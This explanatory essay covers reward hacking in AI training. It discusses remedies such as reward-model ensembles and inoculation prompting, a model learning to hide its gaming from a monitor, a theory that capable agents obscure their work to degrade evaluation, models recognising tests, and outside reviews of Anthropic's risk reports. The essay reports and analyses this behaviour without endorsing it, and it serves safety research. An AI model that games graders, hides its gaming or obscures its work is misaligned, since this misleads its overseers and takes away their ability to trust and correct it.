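Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, judge that developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. Paul Christiano helped invent training on human feedback, one of the methods that need fixing. Each fix still has some effect, though, and they fail in different circumstances.

Closing the loophole is the obvious choice for wireheading, and it leaves the reward for honest work unchanged, but it covers only the loopholes somebody has found. Suppose a second exploit starts as one attempt in a million and also earns 1.00, while honest work earns 0.70. If the owners roll back and lock the grade file, the second exploit makes up half of all attempts after 39 rounds, compared with 26 for the grade-file exploit. If they could also raise the reward for honest work to 0.90, for instance by removing nearly impossible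 tasks, reaching half would take about 130 rounds.

Deng and colleagues argue that loopholes become harder to close as training environments grow more complex and more like real work. They used their simulator to identify the training problems that contributed most to hacking, and confirmed in real training runs that acting on its predictions delayed hacking. The method is useful when the owners can see that something is wrong with a group of problems but can't work out what.

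For metric gaming, the owners can add a measure of whatever the proxy missed. If the grader hardly checks figures, they could add a test of the figures to the grade, so that accurate figures raise the program's score. But each new measure costs money on every summary, and the program can game it too. If the owners take the new measure from their independent checks, they also lose it as a reference measure.

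An older approach combines several reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained groups of reward models and optimised against cautious combinations of their scores, such as the lowest score in the group. If three graders give a summary 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.73 but the lowest score is 0.4, so a summary that only two graders overrate gains little. Cautious combinations nearly eliminated overoptimisation in their best-of-*n* experiments. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members shared some of their errors. When every member overrates the same thing, even the lowest score is inflated. Groups did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when only the final training differed.

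Limiting a model's divergence from its starting version requires no knowledge of the exploit, so it is a useful way to reduce the damage while investigating an unexplained alarm. But the limit also restrains good changes, and it may not prevent an exploit that is close to the model's starting behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty gave no better results than early stopping.

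Inoculation prompting addresses a different problem, the spread of misconduct from gaming to other behaviour. It uses a line in the training prompt that describes hacking as acceptable. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 experiments, this line reduced misconduct in other behaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model hacked more than 99 percent of the time in training. Strict instructions not to hack increased that misconduct when the model hacked anyway.

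Those figures also show the method's limits. The line wouldn't make the summariser's grades any less inflated, and its owners would still have no useful program. Permission may even make the hack more common in training. Inoculation is best seen as insurance against loopholes the developers haven't found, though they have to guess what those might look like well enough to describe them in the prompt.

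### A check that earns rewards becomes a proxy

The most tempting repair is to add to the reward the check that raised the alarm. If readers' answers to factual questions showed that the summaries were padded, this would mean training on those answers.

A check has errors too. They average out across versions of the summariser chosen at random, but not when the owners use the check to choose a version. Suppose quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the check's error has a standard deviation of 0.15, with both normally distributed and independent. If the owners choose the best of twenty versions by the check, that version will score, on average, 0.47 above the mean, of which 0.30 is quality and 0.17 is error. Running the check again won't reveal this if the error comes from something the check always overlooks.

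Training on the check adds to the problem because the program can produce more of whatever the check overrates. Readers' questions tend to be about names, dates and amounts, since those have short answers. A program rewarded on these questions can fill its summaries with such details and leave out why anything happened. The score would rise while the summaries got worse, and the owners could no longer use it to detect the decline.

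A check can act as a reward through an engineer's decisions, even if it never appears in the training script. An engineer who looks at the hidden-test scores after every change and keeps the changes that raise them is using the hidden tests as a reward.

Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its gaming. If alarms become rarer after such training, the owners can't tell from the monitor alone whether the model is gaming less or only hiding it better.

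It follows that some checks should stay out of the reward, and out of everyday decisions as well. One workable arrangement has three sets:

- Working checks, which engineers can run whenever they like and which may enter the reward.
- Release checks, which someone outside the team runs once on each version that is about to go out. The team learns only whether it passed.
- Sealed checks, which nobody opens until there is an alarm or a dispute.

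Each use of a release check reveals some information about it. Once the owners have used one to choose between repairs, they should move it to the working checks, where it can still catch a fault that returns, and replace it with a new one. Before they retire the old check from releases, they should run both checks on the same version. Otherwise they can't tell whether a change in score comes from the system's quality or the new check's difficulty.

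Checks can also become less reliable without anyone training on them. OpenAI points out that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Such a check can still be partly useful. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained a fair guide for ranking models, even though they gave poor estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

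### Can any finite set of checks be enough?

The owners can measure only some of what they care about, however often they replace their checks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that gaming is therefore inevitable under any training method. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort away from the ones that are hard to measure.

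In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* qualities, and the evaluation covers *K* of them. Effort has diminishing returns. The owners give quality *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ, but the agent behaves as if the weights were

- *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for an unmeasured one

where *r*ᵢ is the weight in the reward. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, as opposed to the owners' own aims, drives the agent.

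In the simplest case, a summary has two qualities, readability and accuracy. The grader measures only readability, the owners value both equally (*w* = 1), and *r* = 1. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights.

| *λ* | Effort on readability | Effort on accuracy | Value lost to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
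| 0 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that this happens generally. The agent's weights are lowest, relative to the owners', for the unmeasured qualities. If the agent spent more on one of these than the owners would want, it would also have to spend more on every other quality, which would exceed its budget.

The proof is sound when both the owners' best plan and the agent's plan put some effort into every quality. The paper also claims a loss when some qualities get no effort, but that claim can fail. For example, if accuracy brought so little benefit that the owners would put no effort into it, the agent could do exactly what they wanted.

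A bigger problem is the assumption that the evaluation gives the unmeasured qualities no weight. Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single overall score could cover everything, and reply that one number carries one dimension of feedback, so *K* = 1 and an overall score is the worst case. But one number can depend on many qualities. If the grade is readability plus accuracy, the agent's weights are 1 and 1, and it divides its effort equally, as the owners would. If the grade gives accuracy a weight of only 0.8, the split at *λ* = 0.5 is about 55 to 45, and the owners lose less than 0.2 percent. The loss depends on how far the grade's weights are from the right ones, and the theorem doesn't show that a finite evaluation must get them badly wrong.

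The second theorem concerns agents with many tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and each pair that interacts adds a quality to check, such as whether the agent used one tool's output correctly in another. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. This follows from the assumptions, but the paper's further conclusion that the distortion must keep growing does not.

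An example with many equally valued qualities, *λ* = 0.5 and the same square-root returns shows why. If each measured quality has a reward weight of 1, the owners lose 5.7 percent when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, 3.5 percent when it covers a tenth, and 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because the agent has fewer measured qualities to favour. It grows only if the reward becomes more concentrated. If the total reward weight stays fixed while fewer qualities share it, the loss is about 45 percent at a tenth and 80 percent at a hundredth. Real systems could resemble either case. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and checking whether it does worse on qualities that nobody evaluates, but they report no experiments.

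They present their best-known idea as a conjecture. They suggest that an agent below some level of capability works within the evaluation and only shifts its effort. Above that level, it also spends effort degrading the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. More capable agents could then be worse for their owners over some range of capability.

Such a threshold could arise if obscuring its work takes an agent a fixed amount of effort. Suppose it takes 10 units and raises the agent's reward by 10 percent. If reward grows with the square root of the effort left for the task, obscuring is worthwhile only when the agent has more than about 58 units in total. If the effort needed for obscuring instead grew in proportion to that total, obscuring would be worthwhile at every level of capability or at none. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their own argument for a threshold is incomplete.

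A validator can use the ratio of the agent's weight to the owners' weight for each quality. The owners can estimate the grader's weights by editing old summaries, as in the stress tests, and then monitor the qualities with the lowest ratios. They should compare the ratios with one another because a ratio below 1, which the paper treats as a sign of neglect, doesn't always mean that a quality is neglected. In the two-quality case, a grader that gave readability a weight of 0.8 would produce a ratio of 0.9, and readability would still get 76 percent of the effort.

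### Who pays the validator, and what can they see?

People who check a loop also have incentives. An editor who reports to the engineer in charge of the launch has a reason to approve the summaries, and an outside reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite. Access to evidence matters as much, since an honest reviewer who sees only a selection of it can reach the wrong conclusion.

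Reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show both problems at full scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models and that much of the harm from other misalignment would probably be mitigated. The report includes Claude's assessment of this argument, which is uncomfortably close to letting a model grade itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument for METR in October.

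The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

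So the review supports the conclusion but rejects much of the case for it. That is weak reassurance, because the case gets weaker as models become more capable. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, nobody will know when the conclusion has stopped being true. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

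Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto is still worth disclosing, because readers never see the reviews that a company suppresses. Suppose the risk is high in 20 percent of cases, and a reviewer raises concerns in 70 percent of those and in 10 percent of the rest. After a reassuring review, the chance that the risk is high is about 8 percent. If the company could quietly drop one critical review and commission another, the chance after a published reassuring review would be about 11 percent. With unlimited attempts, it would stay at 20 percent, and readers would learn nothing from the review. Announcing each review before it begins removes most of this problem.

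METR has publicly disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had far more evidence in November, after receiving internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewing employees (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

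METR had more access as a reviewer, but Anthropic redacted much of its accompanying analysis of how fast the company's research was accelerating. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details would help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR where they cannot see the evidence, which makes its independence more important.

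Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for that independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company, and announces that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers still need approval to publish.

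These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, but some dependence remains. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which METR also relies on for its own research. A company that can withdraw this support has some influence over METR, even if it never mentions doing so. NDTV also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

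The summariser's owners can apply the same precautions on a small scale. The editor should report to someone who doesn't depend on the launch, be able to read all the raw records rather than a selection, and earn the same whatever the verdict. The owners can also test the editor by planting a few summaries with known faults among the real ones. Paying the editor for each fault found would be a mistake, because it would reward finding faults in everything.
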